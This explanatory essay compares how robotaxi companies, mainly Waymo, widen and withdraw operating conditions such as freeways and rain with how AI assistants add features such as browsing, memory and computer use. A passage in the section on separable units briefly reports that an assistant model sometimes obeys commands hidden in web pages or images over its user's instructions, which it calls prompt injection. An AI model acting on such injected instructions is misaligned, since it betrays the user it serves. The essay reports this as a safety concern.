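# Operational design domain dimensions and AI capability features as units of staged expansion

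## What robotaxis add and what AI assistants add

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. Robotaxi companies start with a few towns, moderate speeds and mild weather, then add freeways, airports, heavy rain or another city. Companies that build AI assistants also expand their products in steps, but they add abilities, such as voice, memory, web browsing, code execution and control of a computer's mouse and keyboard. Either kind of company can practice staged expansion, which means adding conditions or features in steps and requiring evidence of safety before each step.

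Staged expansion works best when the steps are separate, because each one is then easy to check and reverse. A company could, for example, add night driving, test it, and drop it if it goes badly, without reopening the safety case for everything else. Driving conditions seem to be separate in this way, but AI features may not be, because adding one feature to another can create new risks. An assistant that can both browse the web and remember private notes could leak those notes, which it couldn't do with only one of those abilities.

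### The driving system and its conditions

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering standards body SAE International, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. SAE lists six parts of that task: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and recognizing what is there, responding to it, planning maneuvers, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing the destination.

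The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which engineers designed a driving system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each kind of condition, such as place, light or speed, is an ODD dimension. Robotaxis are at Level 4 on SAE's scale of 0 to 5. At that level, when the vehicle leaves its ODD or something breaks, the automated driving system (ADS) itself has to reach a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop, perhaps on the shoulder or in the lane.

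ISO's standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) classifies the dimensions of an operational design domain (ODD) under three top-level headings. Scenery elements stay in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces, signs and roadworks; traffic lights count as scenery although they change. Environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. ISO also separates the ODD, which is a specification of the system, from the real conditions where the system will run, and accepts that no practical ODD description will cover everything that happens there.

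Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has to file an ODD statement in California. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) is only two pages long, plus maps. The table compares it with the conditions that Waymo (2018) announced for its first driverless tests in the state.

| Dimension | Driverless testing, 2018 | Commercial deployment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Parts of Mountain View, Sunnyvale, Los Altos, Los Altos Hills and Palo Alto | Mapped areas of Northern and Southern California |
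| Roads | City streets, rural roads, highways | All road types open to ride-hailing and delivery, including freeways, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | Posted limits up to 65 mph | All speed limits |
| Weather | Fog and light rain | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night | Day and night |

The intermediate steps were small. An early deployment permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles covered parts of two counties, kept the 65 mph limit, and allowed rain and light fog. By 2026 most dimensions had widened about as far as they could go, and Waymo notes that its descriptions, apart from the map, had not changed since March 2025.

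The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that state law requires a manufacturer to name its ODD when it applies to deploy. Before enlarging the area, the manufacturer must file an amended application and wait for the DMV's approval. The commission then reviews the plan for passenger safety. The DMV approved Waymo's latest enlargement in November 2025, and the commission approved it in August 2026.

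The approved ODD is an outer limit, though. Under the heading "dynamic operating parameters", Waymo reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. Readers therefore can't learn much from the statement about where the cars are driving in a given week.

### How an assistant is built

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a search engine or an email sender. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls to complete a task. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes agents with two parts, the model and a "harness" of ordinary computer code wrapped around it.

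Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's message.
2. The model processes the prompt. Its output is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder.
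3. If the output is a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text.
4. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user instead of another request.

One turn of conversation can contain hundreds of these calls. Everything the model reads, including the rules, the request, the earlier conversation and the result of every call, goes into one growing text, the context. When the context nears its maximum length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Each item is labeled with how much weight it should have, and system and developer instructions rank above the user's. But the model still reads all the items together, so what one tool brings in can influence which tool the model calls next, and this is the main way AI features affect each other.

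The tools also differ in how tightly the developer confines them. Bolin's sample list has a command shell, a planning tool, web search and a third-party weather service. Codex puts the shell in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code run by the AI can reach. The sandbox does not cover the weather service, which has to enforce its own limits.

Voice lets a user speak to the assistant and hear it answer. Browsing lets the assistant fetch and read web pages, and in some products click and type on them. Code execution lets it write and run programs. Anthropic's version lets the model run shell commands and work with files in a sandbox with no internet access. Computer use gives the model screenshots of a desktop and control of the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* divides this into 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, scrolling and typing.

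Memory carries information from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* distinguishes "saved memories", which the user has asked for, from "chat history", which the system gathers from past chats without a request. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has compiled memories in the background. The older version saved them only during a conversation, and mostly on a strong cue.

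### A fixed task and a changing one

An ODD dimension describes the conditions in which an automated driving system does a fixed task. Rain makes steering and recognition harder, but SAE's six subtasks of driving stay the same. An AI feature changes the task itself, because it changes what the system can perceive, store or do. If a user asks a text-only assistant to sort out a trip to Lisbon, it will write some suggestions, but an assistant with browsing and computer use may respond to the same request by buying the tickets. Testing the first assistant on that request therefore gives almost no information about the second.

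People who write ODDs have tried to keep the two apart. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a guide from France's transport ministry, proposes leaving the system's responses out of the ODD. DGITM's reason is that if the ODD listed the particular hazards a system could handle, drivers would have to know that list to predict when the car might hand back control, and they can't be expected to know it.

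The distinction between adding operating conditions and adding capabilities is not strict. DGITM concedes that visibility belongs in the ODD even though it affects what the system can detect, so a limit on fog reflects both the environment and the sensors. Robotaxi companies also change their systems as well as where they operate. For example, the approval that expanded Waymo's operating area in November 2025 also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai. Releasing an AI assistant in another language or to a new group of users is much like adding a city to a robotaxi service, and some researchers have proposed writing ODDs for AI systems.

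The word "feature" means different things in the two fields. SAE defines a driving feature as a function at a given level of automation within a particular ODD, so the definition includes the operating conditions. An AI feature name such as "browsing" identifies an ability but doesn't specify which sites it covers, which users have it, or which other abilities it is available alongside.

### Five tests of a separable unit

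A condition or feature is a separable unit, one that a developer can stage by itself, if it passes five tests:

1. **Clear boundary.** The developer can state what is inside it and what is outside.
2. **Detection in use.** The system can tell, while running, which side of the boundary it is on.
3. **Separate testing.** The developer can test it alone and learn something that stays true later.
4. **Little interaction.** Its risk adds to the other risks, with little extra from the combination.
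5. **Clean removal.** The developer can withdraw it without disabling the rest.

Driving standards already call for clear boundaries. ISO says they should be objective, and in ASAM's *OpenODD*, a machine-readable language for writing ODDs, every attribute must have a yes-or-no boundary. Practice is looser: Waymo's one weather exclusion applies when snow or ice is "widespread", which the statement doesn't quantify. Software boundaries are clearer, at least in principle, because a tool is either on the list that the harness sends to the model or not.

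Detection during use is harder for both robotaxis and AI assistants. DGITM requires ODD descriptors that the system can measure and observe, because a car can stop for ice only if it can sense it. SAE gives the example of a highway system whose ODD requires visible lane lines. The system may continue through a short faded stretch by following its map or the car ahead, and ask the human to take over only if the lines stay faded for longer. An AI harness can identify exactly which tools are on, but the danger often lies in the content those tools return. Anthropic warns that its model, Claude, sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. This is called prompt injection, where an AI system reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. Anthropic runs automatic classifiers over screenshots to catch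 such text, but still advises developers to keep the model away from sensitive data.

Driving has a method for testing an addition separately. ISO has engineers derive test scenarios from the ODD, including some at its edge and some outside it, and ASAM intends its language to let an analyst compare two versions of an ODD and see which scenarios the change added or removed. It is harder to decide which earlier evidence still holds. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* recommends an impact analysis for each enlargement, to find which earlier safety work depends on the conditions that have changed. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of standards, industry reports and research, found a lack of methods for managing such changes, so testing the new part separately is not yet routine even in driving.

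An AI developer can at least switch off every other feature and test the new one alone, but the result may not hold once the other features are back on. Anthropic's starter example for computer use also turns on a text editor and a command shell, because Claude typically uses them alongside it. Testing computer use alone would mean testing a different product from the one in the example.

Memory is harder to remove cleanly than a road type, a weather condition or a computer-use action, because it leaves stored data behind. Waymo can close a road type or pause in a storm, and Anthropic lets developers withhold any of the 17 computer-use actions with one setting. ChatGPT users can also turn memory off, but to remove one remembered fact, OpenAI tells them to delete the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it, then clear the fact from any other chats, files, summaries and connected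 apps that contain it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

### Measuring interaction

The test of little interaction needs a number. Interaction is the part of the risk of a combination that the risks of its parts, taken separately, do not account for. For two conditions or features A and B:

I(A,B) = R(A,B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

In the formula, R(A) is the rate of harm with only A present, R(B) is the rate with only B present, and R(A,B) is the rate with both. Without interaction, the expected rate with both is the rate with neither plus the increase that each causes alone. Interaction is the amount by which the observed rate exceeds that sum.

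In an invented example, a system has 10 incidents per million hours of use with neither feature, 12 with A alone, and 13 with B alone. If the increases of 2 and 3 simply add, the rate with both should be 15. Suppose the developer observes 40. The interaction is then I = 40 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 25, five times the combined increase from A and B separately. A developer who had tested each feature only on its own would have approved both without detecting this interaction.

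The size of the interaction depends on whether risks are expected to add or to multiply. In the example, the choice makes little difference. Addition predicts 15, while multiplication predicts 15.6, because A multiplies the base rate by 1.2 and B multiplies it by 1.3. The choice matters much more when the effects are larger. Suppose the base rate is again 10, but the rate is 30 with A alone, 40 with B alone and 120 with both. Addition predicts 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, so the interaction is the remaining 60. Multiplication predicts 10 × 3 × 4 = 120, so there is no interaction.

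Multiplying the two features' effects is reasonable when they act on successive steps of one process, for example if A triples the number of hostile pages an assistant reads and B quadruples the chance that such a page does damage. An engineer looking for an unexplained mechanism would then find nothing odd in 120 incidents. The additive version is the better guide for deciding whether to release, because the 60 extra incidents happen whether or not anyone can explain them.

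The formula also requires four measurements, which are easier to get for robotaxis than for AI assistants. A robotaxi fleet that works around the clock encounters dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights in ordinary service. If an assistant always ships with both features, ordinary use gives its developer only R(A,B). To get the other three measurements, the developer must deliberately run the assistant with one or both features switched off, and the number of such runs grows quickly as features are added.

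Rare harms make this worse because the estimate includes the random error in all four rates. With a million hours of use in each of the four settings, the invented interaction of 25 would have a standard error of about 9, so the developer could distinguish it from zero. With 100,000 hours in each, the standard error would be about 27, and the developer could not.

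## Freeways: added in 2025 and withdrawn in 2026

On November 12, 2025, Waymo started carrying paying passengers on freeways in driverless cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

Freeways should be an easy condition to stage. They easily meet two tests of a separable unit, a clear boundary and detection in use, because roads are clearly classified as freeways or not and a map can record the classification. It is harder to determine whether Waymo could test freeways separately, whether they interacted with other conditions, and whether Waymo could drop them without stopping the rest of the service.

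### How Waymo prepared

Waymo executives said they had spent more than a year testing on freeways with employees and their guests as passengers, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* puts the testing distance at millions of miles. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" without a human as backup. Even after this testing, Waymo opened freeway trips to only some of its public riders and planned to add more over time.

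Freeway miles are less informative than they sound, because a car can drive for hours without meeting anything difficult. Freeways have no crossroads and hardly any pedestrians, and the traffic all goes one way. When something goes wrong, it happens at 65 miles per hour. Waymo used closed courses and simulation, where engineers can stage dangerous situations as often as they like. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that Waymo used the same software and sensors on freeways as on city streets.

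Waymo also showed reporters videos of its cars coping with rare events such as hydroplaning vehicles, floodwater and animals on the road. But the trouble in 2026 came from roadworks, which The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls a daily feature of American freeways.

Waymo's best-known safety evidence did not cover freeways either. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which Waymo filed two months after the launch, cites the company's comparison showing that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The benchmarks in that comparison are for surface streets, not freeways.

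### What California had approved, and when

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger ODD for Waymo on November 21, 2025, nine days after the freeway launch. The approval added territory and a new vehicle, and Waymo had held permission for freeways since early 2024.

| DMV approval | Utilities commission approval | What the approvals covered |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2022 | August 10, 2023 | San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County |
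| January 11, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, on local roads and freeways, up to 65 mph |
| March 17, 2025 | May 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José, with all road types and all speed limits |
| November 21, 2025 | August 14, 2026 | More of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and the Ojai vehicle |

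The Robot Report noted that the March 2024 approval also set no cap on fleet size. At that point Waymo had tested on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). The first public freeway ride came about 20 months after the approval. Waymo's own decision in November 2025 that the cars were ready was therefore the step that mattered for safety, and the company needed no new approval in California to take it.

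The second column covers only the passenger safety plan, which the California Public Utilities Commission reviews. In it, the company explains, for example, how riders will find the right car, reach a human by phone or deal with a hostile stranger. The DMV judges whether the car can drive safely. While reviewing Waymo's latest plan, the commission's staff asked for more detail on children riding alone and on protecting riders during large disruptions. They approved the plan in August 2026, two months after Waymo declared a safety defect in its freeway driving. The defect was formally outside the scope of their review.

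### The rules for widening and narrowing a permit

California replaced its rules for driverless cars on April 28, 2026, as the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Waymo had received its freeway permission under the earlier rules. The new rules for commercial service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a manufacturer applying for a deployment permit to certify that its vehicles cannot, by design, drive themselves outside the stated ODD. The manufacturer must also describe a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe.

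A larger area is only one of seven kinds of change that need an amended application and the DMV's approval:

- a different level of automation on SAE's scale;
- a new type of roadway;
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher;
- a new geographic area;
- removal of a restricted or commonly occurring condition named in the permit;
- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of operation.

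Weather falls under the fifth item rather than a separate one, because applicants must list bad weather among the conditions their vehicles can't handle. The items don't include driving software, so a manufacturer can change how its cars respond to roadworks without amending the permit, as long as the change doesn't trigger any of the seven items.

Most items on the list are ODD dimensions, and each triggers an amendment by itself, but combining dimensions that are already approved does not. A company with approval for freeways, night driving and rain can drive on freeways on a rainy night, unless its permit says otherwise. An amendment requires an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 autonomous test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", but the rules don't specify how to divide those miles among road types, hours and weather.

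The DMV also can't rely on its 25,000-mile requirement to find this kind of fault, although Waymo had driven much farther than the minimum. Suppose a manufacturer's test cars drive 25,000 miles and never enter a closed lane. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of miles), the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below one such event in about 8,300 miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 freeway miles a week could still have 12 such events a week.

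Narrowing a permit is much quicker. The DMV can order a smaller fleet, shorter hours, a test driver in the car, or a smaller ODD, for example by limiting geographic area, road type or weather. It usually has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once when it finds an "imminent hazard". The company may then ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV decides whether it is satisfied.

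### Thirteen incursions and a recall

The first failures came in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. The dates are from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's defect filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had taken operational measures to make the cars more aware of closures.

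Despite those measures, on May 18 seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for active construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote the next day that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and Waymo soon confirmed that it had paused public freeway rides in all its markets.

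Waymo's Safety Board decided on June 8 to issue a recall, and the company filed the first version of the report with NHTSA on June 17. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, nobody had to take a car to a dealer. The recall was a formal declaration of a defect followed by new software. An ODD dimension, freeway driving, determined its scope. The recall covered all 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation driving systems that could use freeways without a driver and left out those that could not.

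According to the updated report, the new software recognized freeway construction zones better, gave them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in that situation. Waymo also changed its operations to catch planned closures earlier and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

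Waymo began installing the software on June 16, began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and had updated every driverless-capable vehicle by June 29. Freeway trips for public riders resumed in Phoenix on July 29, with other cities to follow (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Waymo told reporters that the return would include areas with construction, according to Gizmodo.

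### The November restriction

The repaired system stayed in public service for about 14 weeks. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

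On November 11 the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and testing. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that the DMV found driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones containing workers and equipment. Waymo said the recent freeway construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

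The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere on the same day. The pause affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which are five of Waymo's 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The fault was in software that could make the same mistake in Arizona.

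Before freeway service can return, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV set no date for a decision, and by early December 2026 there was no report that it had lifted the restriction.

### Interaction or recognition failure?

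The recall is evidence against the idea that driving conditions rarely interact if the cars drove safely on freeways and through roadworks separately but not when the two were combined. If the cars simply failed to recognize some signs and cones, it is evidence of incomplete testing, a more ordinary problem. Waymo's explanation allows for both, since it attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone.

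The dangerous behavior came to light in freeway construction zones, although Waymo had plenty of experience with both freeways and roadworks. This supports the view that the problem was an interaction between the two. Waymo said in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, and it saw no need to pause city driving. It also had millions of freeway miles.

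On a city street, a car that can't interpret traffic cones can stop, usually with little risk. On a freeway, stopping in a live lane risks a crash from behind, so engineers have good reason to make the software keep moving and steer around hazards. The software could then select a gap between two cones as the safest path available. Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards", so this is a plausible guess, but it would explain how software that handles cones at 25 mph could drive between them at 65.

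The Phoenix events fit a recognition failure better. Waymo reported that the cars did not recognize the ramp closures and drove past the signs, and it mentioned no competing hazard. City streets rarely have ramps to close, so years of city roadworks would have given the cars little practice with these signs. On this view, freeway work zones differ from city roadworks and are a part of the freeway that Waymo hadn't tested well enough. Adding freeways meant adding ramp closures, long lines of cones and lane shifts at speed, whether or not anyone listed them.

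The interaction formula gives a clear answer here, though not to the question of mechanism. Let the harm be a car entering a closed work zone, measured per hour of driving near roadworks where there are any. Without roadworks there is no zone to enter, so the rate for freeways alone is zero, and so is the rate with neither condition. The formula becomes:

I(freeway, roadworks) = R(freeway with roadworks) − R(city street with roadworks)

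An interaction, in this sense, exists whenever cars enter closed zones more often on freeways than on city streets. Either a failure to recognize ramp signs or a conflict of priorities would produce one.

Waymo's cars probably had a much higher rate of work zone incursions on freeways than on city streets, but nobody outside the company can calculate the difference, because it has not published how many freeway work zones the cars passed correctly. Suppose a tenth of all the work zones they met between the launch and May 18 were on freeways. If the incursion rate had been the same in the city, 13 incursions on freeways would imply 117 on city streets. None of the earlier recalls listed by The Next Web concerned roadworks; they covered things like utility poles, gates and school buses. However, a car that clips the edge of a work zone at 20 mph may escape notice, and the figure of 10,000 encounters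 a day does not measure how many the cars handled correctly.

The failure in Phoenix was most likely one of recognition, while the Bay Area incursions probably came at least partly from a conflict between two things the software was supposed to do. The best clue is Waymo's repair, which improved recognition but also changed how the software ranks construction zones against other hazards. Waymo would have had little reason to change the ranking unless it had been wrong in at least some cases.

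Recognition failures and conflicts of priorities need different tests. Engineers can fix a recognition failure by collecting more examples of freeway closures and checking that the system identifies them. They can find a conflict of priorities only by presenting two hazards at once, such as a closed lane and a truck braking in the open one. Twenty kinds of hazard make 190 pairs, and a system can pass all 20 single-hazard tests but fail some of the pairs.

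The November incidents don't settle the matter, since they followed a repair aimed at both causes. The traffic break does suggest that the problem is wider than roadworks. Waymo's June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but police can hold back traffic on any stretch of freeway, without cones or signs. A ramp closure, a line of cones and a row of patrol cars all temporarily close a road that the map shows as open. Perhaps temporary closures on fast roads were the condition that Waymo should have staged, and roadworks were only the most common example.

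### What the withdrawal shows

Removing freeways went much better than adding them. Waymo's pause took effect on the day of the DMV's order, and its surface-street service, at more than half a million trips a week, continued, though some trips took longer. The May pause had gone the same way. Both times, Waymo could leave freeways out of its routes without taking apart the software that drove on both kinds of road.

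The withdrawal was also partial. California requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply for commercial service. The November order moved freeways back to the first stage and left city streets at the last. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it could continue gathering the evidence it needs to return. A developer that can only switch a feature on or off for everyone has no such intermediate stage.

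But the DMV's order covered far more than the driving that had failed, since most freeway driving doesn't involve closed lanes. The rules would have allowed a narrower order, such as a ban on driverless cars on freeways with roadworks. That order would have depended on the cars recognizing roadworks, which they had failed to do. Waymo can route around closures that road crews announce in advance, but not around those that nobody has reported yet. When a system can't detect the condition that causes the trouble, the operator has to withdraw from the narrowest wider condition it can detect, which here was the whole freeway network.

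Because freeway service is easy to withdraw, a company also has less to lose by releasing it too early, and so is more tempted to. Waymo restored freeway service after about five weeks of renewed operation without the public, and had to withdraw it again in November. If the old failure rate were one in 5,000 work zones, a company would need about 15,000 work zones in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a repair had lowered it. These should be different work zones, because every car runs much the same software and tends to make the same mistake at the same cones. A hundred cars passing one closure safely is therefore closer to one successful test than to a hundred. The shared software is also why all 13 of the spring incursions fell on three days, seven of them on a single day.

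## Rain, floods, darkness and power cuts

Waymo could stop using freeways within a day because a map shows its cars where the freeways are. Weather has no fixed location, so a storm can reach a car in the middle of a trip and put it outside its ODD while it is still inside its service area. Drizzle also turns into a downpour gradually, so engineers have to choose the point at which a car should stop driving.

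Darkness also comes in degrees, but it is easier to manage than a cloudburst or a power cut, whose exact hour nobody knows in advance. An operator knows years ahead when the sun will set and can refuse any trip that would run past that time.

### Setting a limit and noticing a breach

An operator that wants to limit driving in rain first has to decide what to measure. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) lists four ways weather affects its cars: wet roads create reflections that the cameras pick up, fog and rain alter the sensor data, droplets and dirt foul the sensors, and wet or icy roads are slippery. These effects don't all change together. Ten minutes after a shower ends, the road is still slippery and reflective, and the water at the bottom of a hill may be getting deeper. A limit on inches of rain per hour therefore covers only part of the danger.

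The software in Waymo's cars classifies the weather partly from raindrops on the sensors' windows. It also calculates a measure of visibility that engineers developed using dedicated visibility instruments. Waymo combines the readings from many cars into a map of where fog is thickening or clearing. The company wanted its own map because official weather stations are typically at airports, and conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ a lot from those in the city's Sunset district.

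A car that meets conditions beyond its limits can slow down, take another route or make a safe stop. The operator can also close some areas to the fleet or pause the service. Cars already on the road need time to finish their trips or find somewhere to park, so the operator has to start a pause before the weather reaches the limit. The margin it needs is how fast the weather can worsen multiplied by how long the cars take to get off the road. Suppose the cars can drive safely in up to 2 inches of rain an hour, the rate can rise by half an inch an hour every 10 minutes, and a car needs 20 minutes to finish its trip and park. The operator then has to stop new trips when the rate reaches 1 inch an hour.

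Waymo's public ODD statement contains no figures like these. Its only weather exclusion is snow and ice, so a flooded street in San Francisco isn't clearly outside the ODD, and the limits that matter in a storm are the ones Waymo sets internally.

### Recall 26E026

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and went on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and it was recovered four days later, Traffic Technology Today reported. Nobody was hurt. Another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water in the same city on April 4.

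On April 20, the car detected the flooded lane at least well enough to slow down, but it responded wrongly. On April 24, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, all those fitted to vehicles capable of driverless operation. The defect is defined as occurring in flooded lanes on fast roads: "On higher speed roadways, the Waymo AV may slow but not stop".

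The form has a space for the cause of the defect, and Waymo left it blank. One plausible cause is the way the software weighed the danger of stopping. Let p be the chance that the water ahead is too deep. Stopping is the better choice when

p × (harm of entering deep water) > (1 − p) × (harm of stopping for nothing)

Suppose entering deep water counts as 100 units of harm. A needless stop might count as 1 unit on a quiet street, where traffic can go around, and 25 on a fast road, where another car could hit the stopped one from behind. The car should then stop on the quiet street whenever the chance of deep water is above about 1%, but on the fast road only when it is above 20%. At a 10% chance, the same software would stop on the quiet street and drive on along the fast road. A mistake in these weights or in the depth estimate would be more likely to put a car in the water on a fast road.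 The freeway construction zones may have involved a similar conflict.

As with roadworks, the interaction is the difference between two rates, in this case how often cars drive into deep water on fast roads and how often they do so on slow ones. Waymo has published neither rate. The wording of the recall implies that the difference is large, but that implication rests mainly on what the company chose to treat as the defect, and cars later got stuck in low-speed areas too.

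### Excluding a combination

Waymo applied an interim fix to all the affected vehicles on the day of the accident. The fix used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the "approved scope of operation", excluding further conditions that raised the risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo's cars still drove in rain and on fast roads, except at times and places where a fast road was likely to be flooded.

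This kind of exclusion removes much less service than banning either condition outright. Suppose that intense rain falls in 2% of hours, that 5% of a city's driving is on fast roads that can flood, and that the two are unrelated. Banning all driving in intense rain and all driving on those roads would remove about 7% of the driving. Banning those roads only during intense rain would remove 0.1%. An ODD statement like Waymo's, which lists each dimension on its own line, has no obvious place for such a rule, because neither the rain nor the road is forbidden by itself.

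The rule's weakness is that it depends on predicting floods. A car's map shows which roads are fast, but Waymo can keep the car off those roads before the water rises only if it knows where flooding is about to start.

That prediction failed in Atlanta on May 20. A weather station in the Old Fourth Ward neighborhood measured 4.27 inches of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month*. US meteorologists usually call rain heavy above 0.3 inches an hour, and this was about seven times that rate. An empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. Waymo uses these alerts to guide its operations. None of the company's other internal triggers took effect in time either, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour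 traps driverless car*.

A passenger's experience the same afternoon raises doubts about the boundary of the defect. Rachael Knudsen, an Atlanta Journal-Constitution videographer, got stuck three times on what should have been a 20-minute ride, according to the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). First the car tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church parking lot, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. Then it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and got out by itself. Finally it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while human drivers were getting through in the other, and an agent had to reverse it again.

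At least two of the three stalls differ from the defect in the recall. One happened in a parking lot rather than on a higher-speed roadway, and in another the car entered the water at normal speed instead of slowing. These stalls look more like a general difficulty in judging water, which would also affect slow roads, although the danger is probably greater on fast ones. The parking lot stall also suggests a problem with safe stops. A car is supposed to make a safe stop when conditions get too bad, but in a flood the place where it pulls over may also be under water.

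### Pausing whole cities

After the flooding in Atlanta, Waymo temporarily paused service in whole cities instead of excluding only the dangerous combinations. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that Waymo said on May 21 it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. The fifth city was San Antonio, which had been without passenger service since April. By mid-May, Waymo's cars there were driving autonomously again without passengers, according to Pope (2026), in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*, so Waymo had moved one city back a stage while service continued in the others. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported six suspended cities by May 25. Service in Atlanta resumed on May 27, and Waymo said the other paused cities were running again too, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes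 robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

Weather is harder for Waymo to exclude from its service than freeways, because when it can't predict which streets will flood, it has to stop serving the whole city for as long as the danger lasts. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was the responsible short-term choice, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because everyone else does. He expected Waymo to need more data from floods, probably from supervised or manual driving. Pausing service protects passengers but also stops the ordinary driving that would supply some of that data.

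The permanent remedy has been slow. In its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it. Waymo was still working on the software when it paused the Atlanta service, and it does not appear to have announced a final fix since. The later construction-zone recall got its software fix within weeks.

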